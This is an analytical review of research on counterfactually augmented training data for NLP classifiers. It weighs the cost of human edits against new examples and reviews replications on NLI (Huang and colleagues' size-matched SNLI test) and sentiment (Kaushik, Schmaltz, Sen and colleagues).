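Bowman and colleagues describe the transfer results for the new protocols as substantially worse than the baseline. For RoBERTa, going by the individual scores, three tasks with very little data account for 80% to 90% of the gap between the baseline and each editing protocol. The largest part comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The baseline scored 76.9% on it, against 65.4% and 68.3% for the editing protocols, and the researchers note that few of their models beat chance there. With XLNet, the baseline led by less than a point. There is good evidence that editing did not help transfer, but the evidence that it did much harm is weaker.

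Their explanation is that people write more creatively when given a blank box, which is useful for pretraining, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They did not test this directly. They also skipped a second check of the labels in every set, so differences in label quality could partly explain the results.

### What an edit costs

The figures on time and pay come from different workers doing different jobs, but they narrow the range for *r*. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) give a price for new NLI hypotheses in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. They aimed to pay $15 an hour, and the times below for their study are calculated from that rate.

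| Work | Time per example | Pay per example |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a film review (Kaushik and colleagues) | about 5 minutes | $0.65 |
| Revising an NLI sentence (Kaushik and colleagues) | about 4 minutes | $0.65, or half that |
| Editing a yes/no question (Khashabi and colleagues) | – | $0.20 |
| Writing or editing an NLI hypothesis (Bowman and colleagues) | 1 to 1.3 minutes | – |
| Writing an NLI hypothesis (Vania and colleagues) | 1.2 to 1.6 minutes | $0.30 to $0.40 |
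| Expert edits, most datasets (Gardner and colleagues) | 1 to 3 minutes | – |

The ratio of 0.33 for questions comes from the $0.20 that Khashabi and colleagues give for an edit and a guess of $0.60 for a new question. The guess is reasonable for questions written to order. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) quotes a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-annotated example, which would put *r* between 0.2 and 0.4. But nobody paid for BoolQ questions to be written, and a team that already had real questions would pay only for passages and answers. Khashabi and colleagues also don't say whether the $0.20 covers the workers who checked each edit.

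Ordinary film reviews need no annotator, so a cost ratio between revised and ordinary reviews means little. NLI matters more for the later dispute, but the pay per revised pair has to be estimated. Kaushik and colleagues report paying $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, for a total of $10,778.14. They asked for about 5,000 revised reviews and 10,000 revised sentence pairs, and three workers checked each pair. At $0.65 for every revised text and $0.15 for every check, the total would be about $14,250. If $0.65 instead paid for a whole NLI task, in which a worker made two revisions, the total would be about $11,000, much closer to the reported figure. On that reading, a revised pair cost about $0.33 before checking.

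A revision therefore cost about 0.8 to 1.1 times as much as a new hypothesis ($0.30 to $0.40) on the cheaper reading, and 1.6 to 2.2 times as much on the more expensive one. Revisions also took longer. Even if the 4 minutes covered two revisions, each took 2 minutes, which is more than annotators in either of the other NLI studies took to write a hypothesis. The revision times come from pilot studies with different workers and different text, so the exact ratio means little. Bowman and colleagues made the only comparison within a single pool of annotators and found a ratio of about 1.

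A realistic *r* for human edits of NLI examples is therefore 1 or somewhat higher, and none of this evidence supports a figure as low as 0.33. Huang and colleagues assumed that editing takes as long as writing, which if anything underestimates editing time. The expert times leave some room for a lower ratio, since a one-minute edit would be competitive, but Gardner and colleagues were NLP researchers making test sets, and an hour of their time costs more than an hour of a crowdworker's. Human editing doesn't seem to have become faster since. *BC Protocol* (2026), which proposes collecting contrasting cases during expert dialogues, still gives 4 to 5 minutes for a manual counterfactual rewrite.

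Cheaper examples can also produce a worse model for the same budget. Vania and colleagues compared paying workers to write hypotheses with paying them only to label sentence pairs that a program had matched. Labelling cost about half as much, so the same budget bought more than twice as many training pairs. With news as the source text, RoBERTa trained on 2,734 written examples averaged 56.6% over nine NLI test sets, against 52.8% with 6,627 matched pairs. With Wikipedia text, one matching method scored about the same as writing and another scored much lower. In the terms used above, *r* was about 0.5 and *v* was usually no higher.

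When machines do the editing, an edit can instead cost more than a new example. *Learning More from Less* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about charts, generated about 4,000 counterfactual pairs for $162, or 4 cents each. That is far below any human price, but its 10,000 seed charts, also machine-made, cost $71, less than a cent each. An edit cost nearly six times as much as a new chart. On one benchmark, models trained on the pairs still matched the accuracy of models trained on a much larger ordinary set, at about a thirteenth of the cost. The training method also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edits.

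## October 2020: the size-matched SNLI replication

If revising an NLI pair costs about as much as writing a new one, revisions are a better use of money only if each one improves a classifier more than a new pair does. In October 2020, Huang and colleagues at New York University tested this. Using the edited SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had published, they ran a comparison missing from the original work. They trained some models on those pairs and others on the same number of ordinary pairs, then tested them all on MNLI.

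The augmented data gave no advantage, and the paper appeared that November at a workshop for negative results. In the proceedings, *First Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (2020), the organisers Rogers, Sedoc and Rumshisky invited reports of failed methods, especially those that "many practitioners would think reasonable to try", a description that fits counterfactual editing well.

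### Three training sets, many runs

Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard versions. The augmented training set contained about 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,666 seeds and four revisions of each. For the size-matched baseline, they drew 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI and repeated the draw five times so that the comparison would not depend on a single sample. A smaller baseline used only the 1,666 seeds.

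Huang and colleagues chose these pairs partly because no model had guided the people who edited them. They contrasted the pairs with Adversarial NLI, a collection whose writers worked against a particular model. The BoolQ edits of Khashabi and colleagues had the same complication, since RoBERTa had guided the editors.

They ran each round of training 20 times. For each run, they randomly picked one of three learning rates (how far each training step moves the model), a batch size of 32 or 64 examples per step, and a random seed. Each run made up to 20 passes through the data, stopping early once accuracy on held-out validation examples no longer improved. They then compared the median scores. A median describes a typical run and is hardly affected by one failed run, which is a clear improvement on the single runs in the original experiments.

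### No advantage on MNLI

On MNLI, models trained on the augmented set did better than models trained on the seeds, but no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. A comparison with the seeds alone would have suggested that the counterfactual revisions helped.

Huang and colleagues used a large test set of about 20,000 pairs, combining the matched and mismatched halves of MNLI's validation data. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of test pairs is about 0.3 points, compared with about 2.8 points for the 260 MultiRC questions that Khashabi and colleagues used. Variation between training runs is the bigger source of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues show the spread of the runs alongside the medians but report no significance test.

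Similar accuracy from equally many pairs suggests that a revision was worth about as much as a new pair, or *v* ≈ 1 in the notation used for the cost comparison. That estimate is loose, because accuracy usually rises more slowly as a training set grows. Suppose it rises with the logarithm of the number of pairs:

- If a revision were worth half a new pair, the augmented set would be equivalent to about 5,000 ordinary pairs. It would still deliver about two thirds of the improvement that comes from going from 1,666 ordinary pairs to 8,330.
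- If a revision were worth one and a half new pairs, the improvement would be only about a fifth larger than with ordinary pairs.

Variation between runs could easily hide differences of that size. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for revisions, but much weaker evidence about a small advantage or disadvantage.

Huang and colleagues also ran several tests where shortcuts lead to mistakes. These matter because MNLI accuracy might hide a benefit of CAD. The negation shortcut still works to some extent on MNLI, so a model that gives it up loses some correct answers, which could cancel out the gains from better reasoning. If that happened, the augmented models should have scored higher than the unaugmented ones on the other tests.

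In the original experiments, BERT did worse on ordinary SNLI pairs after training on the augmented set. If RoBERTa had the same deficit on SNLI and none on MNLI, training on the augmented data would reduce its drop in accuracy from SNLI to MNLI, which some people would call robustness. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues did not report accuracy on SNLI. A smaller drop caused by lower SNLI accuracy would not make the classifier more accurate on MNLI.

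### "And false is not true"

The diagnostic tests covered ten categories, six from the stress tests of Naik and colleagues and four from the GLUE diagnostic set. In most categories, models trained on the augmented set scored about the same as models trained on ordinary samples of the same size. But on the negation test, the augmented models scored below the size-matched models and even below models trained only on the seed examples.

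The negation test uses MNLI's validation pairs, with "and false is not true" added to every hypothesis. "The man wears glasses and false is not true" is true exactly when "The man wears glasses" is, so the correct label stays the same.

A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction now finds "not" in every pair. It will still label the real contradictions correctly, but it will start to mislabel entailments and neutral pairs. In the extreme case, it predicts "contradiction" every time and is right about a third of the time, because the three labels are roughly equally common.

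The augmented and size-matched models did about equally well on the unaltered MNLI pairs, so general weakness can't explain why the augmented models fell behind once the clause was added. The augmented models even beat the seed models on the unaltered pairs, but did worse than them on the altered ones. An odd ending doesn't seem to be enough to cause the gap either, because the word-overlap test adds "and true is true" in the same place, and Huang and colleagues singled out only the negation test.

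The size-matched models did better than the models trained on revised text, with just as much training data. This suggests that the revisions themselves, rather than any additional SNLI-style training, strengthen the shortcut.

Huang and colleagues speculated that the edits had amplified a link between negation and contradiction already in the seed examples, and Joshi and He later found support for this by counting labels. The amplification probably came from the revised hypotheses, where editors could change a label by adding or deleting "no".

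Huang and colleagues write that the added clause introduces the word "no", but the word is "not". A shortcut tied strictly to "no" would not respond to "not", so their explanation holds only if the model treats negation words as interchangeable. That is plausible for a pretrained model like RoBERTa, but the experiment does not test it.

The result is compatible with the original finding that augmented data weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A hypothesis-only classifier uses every cue in the hypothesis at once, so its overall accuracy can fall even as one cue becomes stronger.

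With ten categories to compare, one might look bad by chance. But the deficit appeared against both baselines, and the editing procedure offers an obvious mechanism for it, so chance seems the less likely explanation. Still, the introduction's unqualified claim that training on such data yields less robust models is too strong. The abstract's wording, that augmentation "can hurt performance", is more careful.

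The HANS scores were all below 3%, so they can't show which training set was better. But they imply that models trained on the augmented data still inferred entailment from shared words. That isn't very surprising, since the editing instructions had no rule about how many words a hypothesis could share with its premise.

### Counting word sequences

If a revision is no better than an ordinary pair, the gain over the seeds may come simply from more varied text. To look into this, Huang and colleagues counted the distinct n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in each training set. For example, "A woman uses a tool" contains two 4-grams: "A woman uses a" and "woman uses a tool". The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

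| Length of sequence | Seeds (1.7k pairs) | Augmented (8.3k pairs) | Ordinary SNLI (8.3k pairs) | Augmented relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 | 77% |
| 2 words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 | 71% |
| 3 words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 | 69% |
| 4 words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 | 71% |

Adding the revisions made the training set five times as large but only doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500. That is about 3.2 new sequences for each of the 6,664 added pairs. An ordinary SNLI sample of the same size had 60,200 distinct sequences. If the seeds are typical of a small SNLI sample, each additional ordinary pair contributed about 5.8 new ones.

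Light editing makes a low figure likely, because replacing one word in the middle of a sentence can create at most four new four-word sequences. Repetition also lowers the figure, because each revised pair changes one sentence and copies the other. A seed pair and its four revisions therefore contain three different premises and three different hypotheses, while five ordinary pairs could have five of each. The augmented set has about 10,000 different sentences, compared with up to 16,600 in an ordinary sample. Copied sentences alone could account for the missing 30% of sequences.

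The gain over the seeds fits the diversity account, since the augmented set has more varied text and training on it gives higher accuracy on MNLI. But the augmented set also has five times as many labelled pairs, and it includes direct examples of how a small change can alter a label. Any of these differences could have produced the gain, and a count made after the fact can't separate their effects.

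Variety explains the comparison between the two large training sets less well. Ordinary SNLI had about 40% more distinct four-word sequences than the augmented set, yet gave similar accuracy on MNLI. Additional variety may stop helping much at this size. Alternatively, the revisions may supply something that makes up for their repetitive text, as advocates of CAD would expect. Variety also cannot explain the negation result, where the augmented models did worse than models trained on half as many distinct sequences.

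Counting n-grams is a crude way to measure variety. Changing a red shirt to a blue one creates several new n-grams but teaches a classifier very little about inference. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) describes more controlled tests that varied specific properties of the training examples for a BERT model already trained on MNLI. The model needed a relatively wide variety of syntactically complex sentences to learn the dative alternation, the choice between "gave the boy a ball" and "gave a ball to the boy". In a test of numerical reasoning, it failed to generalize to different ranges of numbers. An n-gram count would measure these kinds of variety only indirectly.

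SNLI contains the data for a better control. Its workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption, so a size-matched baseline could consist of about 2,800 captions with all three of their hypotheses. This baseline would repeat premises, as the augmented set does, but workers wrote its hypotheses from scratch instead of editing existing ones. If the augmented set beat this baseline but only tied with the random samples, that would suggest that the edits help but repeating premises hides the benefit. Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

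### How far the result reaches

The augmented set had only a fifth as many independent seeds as the size-matched samples had independent pairs. The comparison is fair for deciding which data to buy, because buyers of revised data also pay for its repetition, but this difference seriously confounds any test of whether a contrasting pair contains information that ordinary pairs lack. Starting from 8,300 seeds would remove the confound, but with four revisions of each, the augmented set would have more than 41,000 pairs, and the comparison would be confounded by size instead. No design that keeps revisions together with their seeds can match both the number of pairs and the number of seeds.

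Huang and colleagues also tested only one proportion of revisions. Four fifths of the pairs in the augmented set were edited, compared with half of the film reviews in the sentiment experiments. They did not, for example, mix a thousand revisions into several thousand ordinary pairs. They also did not add the revisions to all of SNLI, as a practitioner probably would, since the full collection already exists.

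Huang and colleagues could measure how much results varied between their five samples of ordinary SNLI, but all the augmented runs used the same edits to the same 1,666 seeds. Different seeds or editors might have produced a somewhat better or worse training set.

Early stopping also differed between conditions, because each run used the validation set that belonged to its training data rather than a shared one. *PairCFR* (2024), a paper on a training method for such data, reports that the edited collection has 200 seeds for validation, and Kaushik and colleagues list 800 revised validation pairs. The augmented models therefore presumably stopped when they did best on a set that was four fifths edited text, while the ordinary models stopped when they did best on ordinary SNLI. The models trained on seeds presumably had only the 200 seeds for validation, and at 75% accuracy a score on 200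 pairs has a standard error of about 3 points. None of these validation sets closely resembles MNLI, so it is hard to guess which condition benefited.

Some of the gain over the seeds may also come from additional training steps rather than from the revisions. Every model could make up to 20 passes through its training data, which in batches of 32 is about 1,000 steps for the 1,666 seed pairs and 5,200 for the 8,330 pairs in the augmented set. Huang and colleagues chose long training because earlier research had found that it makes fine-tuning on small datasets more stable, but the seed models trained for the fewest steps. The size-matched comparison doesn't have this problem.

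Finally, they tested only RoBERTa-base, whereas the out-of-domain gains on sentiment came from BERT. The NLI and sentiment results differ in the task, the source text and the pretrained model, so comparing them can't show which of the three matters. Joshi and He later compared BERT and RoBERTa directly.

### What edited pairs are still good for

Given these limits, editing may still have some benefit, but revised NLI pairs would be worth buying at the price of new ones only if they were clearly more useful, and on MNLI they were not. Assuming that both take about as long to produce, Huang and colleagues saw "no obvious value" in crowdsourcing such revisions as training data "under current protocols". This conclusion applies to NLI and doesn't challenge the sentiment gains.

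The improvement over the seeds still matters to anyone who has a small labelled dataset and cannot get more text of the same kind. For example, a hospital with a few hundred usable records can edit them but may not be able to collect thousands more. In that case the size-matched baseline is not an option, so the useful comparison is with the seeds alone.

Huang and colleagues also continued to recommend counterfactual edits for test sets. A lightly edited test pair shows whether a model's prediction responds to the change that matters, because the text shared by the pair keeps everything else the same. The edits also take a manageable amount of time. At the pace Gardner and colleagues reported for most of their datasets, 1,000 expert edits take 17 to 50 hours, and many of their test sets had fewer than 1,000 edits.

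For training data, Huang and colleagues suggested that experts might guide crowdworkers towards edits that counteract a known shortcut. For negation, the experts could require an editor to write an entailment that contains "not", or a contradiction without any negation word. Huang and colleagues did not test guided editing and left open how to find the shortcuts worth targeting.

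## 2020 to 2022: re-testing the sentiment gains

Huang and colleagues' null result applied only to NLI. The sentiment gains already had a size-matched baseline, but they were measured on out-of-domain test sets with unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. In their October 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison on evenly split test sets. Training on the augmented data still gave higher accuracy, though usually by a smaller margin. Other researchers trained different models on the same reviews and tested them on tweets, with mixed results.

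### The same comparison on balanced tests

As before, one training set had 3,400 original reviews and the other had 1,707 originals with their revisions. The table gives the advantage of the augmented set in percentage points. The old gains are calculated from the scores Kaushik and colleagues published in February 2020. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM) are linear classifiers that work from word counts.

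| Model | Amazon, old | Amazon, new | Twitter, old | Twitter, new | Yelp, old | Yelp, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 15.7 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| SVM | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | 16.8 | 2.5 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Ten of the twelve gains shrank and two grew, but all twelve stayed positive. The new comparison does not include ELMo, the one model that had done worse on Amazon reviews with the augmented set.

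These changes can't all be attributed to label balance, because the Bi-LSTM is also a different network. The new version has word vectors six times as long, a larger hidden layer, self-attention in place of max-pooling and a lower learning rate. After training on the augmented set, it scored 84.8% on revised film reviews, compared with 92.0% for the old version. Its smaller gains therefore can't be attributed to the new test sets.

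For the other three models, the two papers report identical scores on original and revised film reviews, to the decimal place. Fine-tuning BERT again would almost certainly have changed its scores slightly, so Kaushik and colleagues probably reused the trained models, or at least the old scores. The changes therefore most likely come from the test sets. Kaushik and colleagues say that they enforced an even split but not how, so the new sets may differ from the old ones in other ways too.

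The size of the changes is plausible for label balance. If a fraction *p* of the old test set has the more common label, and the new set is a balanced sample of the old one, then

old accuracy − new accuracy = (*p* − 0.5) × (accuracy on the common label − accuracy on the rare label)

The accuracy of Naive Bayes on Amazon rose from 66.9% to 74.3% when trained on ordinary reviews, and fell from 82.6% to 78.6% when trained on augmented data. If 80% of the old Amazon reviews had the same label, the ordinary classifier would have been right on about 62% of reviews with the common label and 87% of those with the rare one, and the augmented classifier on about 85% and 72%. Most of the augmented classifier's old 15.7-point gain over the ordinary one would then have come from a shift towards the common label.

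For BERT on tweets, the uneven test set instead understated the gain from augmentation. The augmented model scored about the same on the uneven and balanced test sets (82.9% and 82.8%), while the ordinary model fell from 79.3% to 72.6%. The ordinary model apparently favoured the common label, which raised its score on the uneven set.

The 10.2-point gain is still suspicious, because the ordinary baseline did worse than the same model trained on half as much data. BERT scored 76.4% on the balanced tweets when trained on only the 1,707 original reviews, but 72.6% when trained on 3,400. The Bi-LSTM also did worse with the larger set, falling from 59.3% to 50.7%, which is about chance. The augmented Bi-LSTM scored 58.2%, which is 7.5 points above the larger-set baseline but 1.1 points below the smaller-set one. Either these were poor training runs or the additional film reviews made the networks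 worse at classifying tweets.

### A linear model of the edit

Kaushik and colleagues also tried to explain why the edits should help. Their model has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with a common cause *z*. For film reviews, *x*₁ could be how favourable the opinion words are and *x*₂ how much the review talks about horror. A low budget might then be the common cause, if it makes a film more likely to be both a horror film and a bad one. Only *x*₁ affects the label *y*:

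- *x*₁ = *bz* + noise
- *x*₂ = *cz* + noise
- *y* = *ax*₁ + noise

A linear regression on both features gives *x*₁ a weight of *a* and *x*₂ a weight of zero, because *x*₂ adds nothing once *x*₁ is known. The spurious feature, *x*₂, becomes useful only when *x*₁ is measured with error, since it then carries information about *z*, and so about the true value of *x*₁.

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, and *z* and every noise term have a variance of 1. The weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are then 1 and 0 with no measurement error, 0.6 and 0.2 with an error variance of 1, and one third each with an error variance of 3. As the error variance grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5.

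Reviews contain no measurement error in the ordinary sense, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the text imperfectly, with a similar effect. An editor who changes *x*₁ and leaves *x*₂ alone breaks the correlation between them, so *x*₂ no longer improves the prediction and its weight returns to zero, even if the measurement of *x*₁ is still imperfect.

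They give a second version in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words. In this version, a classifier uses both features even without measurement error, and editing breaks the spurious connection in the same way.

The model explains why a classifier would stop using "horror", but it doesn't guarantee better accuracy on other text, because accuracy also depends on whether genre and opinion are linked differently there. The model assumes that editors leave the spurious feature unchanged, which is reasonable for film genres but not for negation in NLI hypotheses.

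### Replacing words at random

The model also predicts that adding noise to the causal feature should make a classifier depend more on the spurious one and do worse out of domain, while noise in the spurious feature should have the opposite effect. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues took the 1,707 original reviews and replaced either the words that editors had changed or the words that editors had left alone with random words from the vocabulary. They increased the share of those words replaced from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, training five times at each level. The table gives percentage accuracies with none or all of the words replaced.

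| Training reviews | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Edited words replaced | 76.7 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| Unedited words replaced | 78.0 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM's results matched the prediction. Replacing the edited words reduced its Yelp accuracy to about chance, while replacing the unedited words raised it slightly. (Its starting score of 87.8% on film reviews looks doubtful, because another table in the same paper gives 80.0% for the same training set.) BERT's results fit the prediction only in relative terms, because replacing the unedited words also lowered its Yelp accuracy, by 13.6 points compared with 31.4 for the edited words.

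This pattern didn't appear when the researchers used a network's attention weights to choose the important words. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp was 75.9% when they replaced all of those words and 74.4% when they replaced all the others. People seem to have identified something about the text that the attention weights missed.

However, none of these models trained on revised reviews. The experiment shows that the words people edit carry most of the signal that transfers, but ordinary new reviews also contain opinion words. Only the 3,400-against-3,400 comparison addresses whether training on revised reviews helps a classifier more than training on new ones.

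The NLI half of the experiment has the same limitation, so it doesn't answer Huang and colleagues. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT only on ordinary SNLI pairs with some words replaced, never on revised pairs. They kept only pairs in which people had highlighted at least ten words as reasons for the label. No neutral pair had that many, so BERT only had to tell entailment from contradiction. The heavy losses on MNLI after replacing the highlighted words are compatible with a revised pair being no more useful for training than a new one.

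### How good was the BERT baseline?

Some of the word-replacement results also complicate the sentiment comparison. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the balanced out-of-domain tests. For the second and third rows, the researchers used a saliency method, which estimates how much each word influences a model's output, to divide the words of the 1,707 reviews into influential words and the rest. For each row, they then replaced a tenth of the words in one group.

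| BERT's training reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| 1,707 original, 10% of influential words replaced | 82.4 | 82.6 | 88.3 |
| 1,707 original, 10% of other words replaced | 77.5 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| 3,400 original | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| 3,400 original and revised | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

BERT did about as well with half as many reviews, no revisions and some random words mixed in as it did with the augmented set. Its accuracy was slightly lower on Amazon and Twitter and higher on Yelp. Replacing influential words had nearly the same effect on Twitter and Yelp as replacing the others, so the choice of words can't be the main reason for the result.

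A little noise may make BERT less prone to overfitting. Or the unaltered model may have come from a poor training run. Its scores on film reviews are the ones published in February 2020, apparently from a single run, whereas the altered versions' scores are averages of five runs. A poor run would also explain why the unaltered model scored 82.2% on revised film reviews while both saliency versions scored over 92%.

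These rows show the cases where the noise helped most. When the researchers used attention weights or the human edits to choose the words, replacing a tenth of them helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. Even so, changes unrelated to counterfactual editing moved BERT's scores by more than the 2.3 and 3.3 points that the augmented set gained on Yelp and Amazon, so those two gains are weak evidence by themselves.

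The linear classifiers' gains, between 3.7 and 8.7 points on the three balanced tests, are more reliable. Naive Bayes and SVMs don't start from random weights, so their scores don't vary between runs on the same data, although a different sample of ordinary reviews could still shift the baseline.

As one more control, Kaushik and colleagues used four style-transfer programs to rewrite positive reviews as negative and vice versa. Each of the resulting sets also contained 3,400 reviews, half of them originals. Every classifier was more accurate on every source when trained on the human-edited set than on any of these sets, so rewriting a review to flip its label is not enough to produce the gain.

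They write that the machine-flipped sets "often" did better than the same amount of original data, but this is true in only 8 of the 48 comparisons in their table. Six of the eight are on tweets with the Bi-LSTM or BERT, where the ordinary baselines were suspiciously low.

### Revisions without their originals

The original experiments did not establish whether a revision has to appear alongside the review it came from. Schmaltz (2019) tested this directly in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*. The paper mainly presents a method for tracing a classifier's decision to individual words, but a later version added experiments on the edited film reviews.

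The new training set kept the 1,707 revisions but replaced their originals with other IMDb reviews, bringing the total back to 3,400. If the revisions are useful because they are paired with their originals, this unpaired set should do worse than the paired one.

Schmaltz trained a small convolutional network on top of a frozen BERT model, which supplies word representations but does not change during training. Most of the experiments used the case-sensitive version of BERT-large. A check on tweets used the smaller, lower-case BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues had fine-tuned. The 4,750 tweets came from the SemEval test set and were evenly split between positive and negative. The expert edits are film reviews that Gardner and colleagues revised. All scores are percentage accuracies.

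| Training reviews | Original | Revised | Expert edits | Tweets, BERT-large | Tweets, smaller BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 75.7 |
| 1,707 original and their revisions | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| 1,707 revisions and other originals | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 75.1 | 75.2 |

Pairing made little difference on edited text. On revised reviews, the paired set improved accuracy by 7.8 points over ordinary data and the unpaired set by 7.0, a difference of about four of the 488 test reviews. On the expert edits, the gains were 10.6 points with the paired set and 8.8 with the unpaired set.

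Schmaltz concluded that much of the benefit on revised reviews comes from exposure to the unusual language of revisions. For example, one editor turned "Highly, hugely recommended!" into "Highly, hugely not recommended!" A classifier trained only on crowdworkers' edits could tell original reviews from revised ones about 80% of the time, and was nearly as good at spotting experts' edits, at 78%. This helps explain why the augmented models do so well on test sets edited by either group.

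Schmaltz also treats the unpaired revisions as a stand-in for ordinary reviews from another domain, and suggests that such reviews might bring similar benefits at lower cost. The experiment shows that revisions don't need to be paired with their originals, but not that other text could replace the revisions. Unpaired revisions still balance a word like "horror" across the two labels on average, which ordinary reviews from another source might not do.

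With training sets of 3,400 reviews, the revisions did not improve accuracy on tweets, the only test here with text from a different source. The paired set lowered accuracy by 13.6 points with BERT-large and by 2.2 with the smaller model. With the unpaired set, BERT-large was 2.7 points less accurate than with ordinary data. The smaller model came within half a point of its accuracy with ordinary data, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 0.6 points.

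Schmaltz speculates that pairing teaches the classifier to rely too much on the exact words that editors swapped. Few of those words appear with the same capitalization in tweets, which could explain why pairing hurt the case-sensitive model most.

There is some evidence that the revisions made the classifier concentrate on the words people considered relevant, as Kaushik and colleagues had hoped. Schmaltz measured how well each classifier picked out the words that editors had changed, using an F0.5 score, which rewards precision more than completeness. On original reviews, the score was 10.5 out of 100 with ordinary training data, 15.8 with the unpaired set and 20.1 with the paired set. Pairing no longer helped once the decision threshold was adjusted on 245 reviews, when both sets scored 32.4. The greater focus on relevant words with paired data also didn't lead to better accuracy on tweets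 with training sets of this size.

The larger training sets tell a different story. These results are for tweets with about 19,000 original reviews:

| Training reviews | Tweets, BERT-large | Tweets, smaller BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 original | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 66.9 | 72.6 |
| The same, without the revised reviews' originals | 76.5 | 76.9 |

The first and last sets are the same size, and the one with revisions did better by 4.5 points with BERT-large and by 8.4 with the smaller model. With the smaller model, adding revisions to the full collection raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and then removing their originals raised it by another 4.3. With BERT-large, removing the originals changed accuracy by nearly ten points, although they were less than a tenth of the data. Such large changes from removing so little data suggest that accuracy on tweets varies a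 lot between training runs, and Schmaltz gives only one score for each combination.

Both models also did worse on tweets when trained on 19,000 original reviews than when trained on 3,400. This supports the idea that training on more film reviews can make a classifier worse on tweets, which might explain some of the low baselines that Kaushik and colleagues reported.

The two studies disagree about tweets when the training sets have 3,400 reviews, and it is hard to say why. With similar training data and the same version of BERT, the augmented model scored 82.8% on tweets for Kaushik and colleagues and 73.5% for Schmaltz. The studies used different tweets, and one fine-tuned BERT while the other froze it. Schmaltz did not test on Amazon or Yelp reviews, so this experiment provides no evidence against the gains there.

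### An independent test on tweets

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, studied sentiment along with sexism and hate speech. For sentiment, they used the same film reviews and compared training on originals with training on an equally large set in which revisions replaced half of the originals, so each set apparently had about 1,700 reviews, half as many as in the earlier comparisons. They kept revised reviews out of the test sets to avoid inflating the augmented models' scores.

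The out-of-domain test set was 2,104 tweets from a Kaggle competition. Label imbalance is not a concern, since 52% of the tweets were positive. Each model was trained five times. The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for positive and negative texts. The table shows it multiplied by 100.

| Model | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, augmented | Tweets, ordinary | Tweets, augmented |
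|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86 | 81 | 58 | 74 |
| BERT | 89 | 85 | 83 | 85 |

Logistic regression (another linear classifier) and BERT both did worse on film reviews and better on tweets after training on the augmented set. The gain on tweets was 16 points for logistic regression but only 2 for BERT, and both gains were significant at the 1% level. The significance test compares two classifiers' mistakes on the same texts, so it accounts for the choice of tweets but not for the choice of training reviews.

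Part of the large gain comes from correcting a bias towards one label. For logistic regression trained on ordinary reviews, the F1 score was 71 for positive tweets, which implies a score of 45 for negative ones. The classifier labelled far too many tweets positive. Augmentation raised the positive score to 77 and the negative one to about 71. Adjusting the decision threshold on a few labelled tweets could have corrected some of this bias, and would have cost much less than 850 revisions. BERT did not have this bias, and its scores for the two labels rose by about the same amount.

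Sen and colleagues also checked which words had the most weight in the logistic regression. With the augmented set, more of the top words expressed feelings and fewer were specific to film, such as "script". As they raised the share of revisions, the score on tweets rose and then fell, and they recommend using equal numbers of originals and revisions. A set made up mostly of revisions, like the NLI collection with four per seed, might therefore have too many, although they tested the proportions only with logistic regression and not on NLI.

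Another experiment replaced words in the test reviews with synonyms. BERT's score fell from 89 to 83 with ordinary training and from 85 to 81 with augmented training, so the augmented model lost fewer points but still scored lower.

### Weaker evidence for a null result

The evidence for a null result is clearly weaker for sentiment than for NLI. On MNLI, Huang and colleagues found no advantage for revised text at equal size over many runs. For sentiment, every classifier Kaushik and colleagues tried did better on all three balanced tests with the augmented set, and Sen and colleagues independently found a gain on different tweets. Schmaltz's results on tweets are mixed. Revisions gave no gain at equal size with 3,400 reviews, but the unpaired set gave a gain with 19,000.

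The remaining gain is modest, however. For linear classifiers, it is about 4 to 9 points of accuracy on balanced tests, plus the larger F1 gain that came partly from correcting a bias. For a fine-tuned BERT, 2 or 3 points is a fair estimate if the 10.2-point gain on Twitter is due in large part to a poor baseline. The NLI replication used 20 runs per round and five samples of ordinary data. No sentiment experiment here has those safeguards, so a BERT gain of 2 or 3 points could still be noise.

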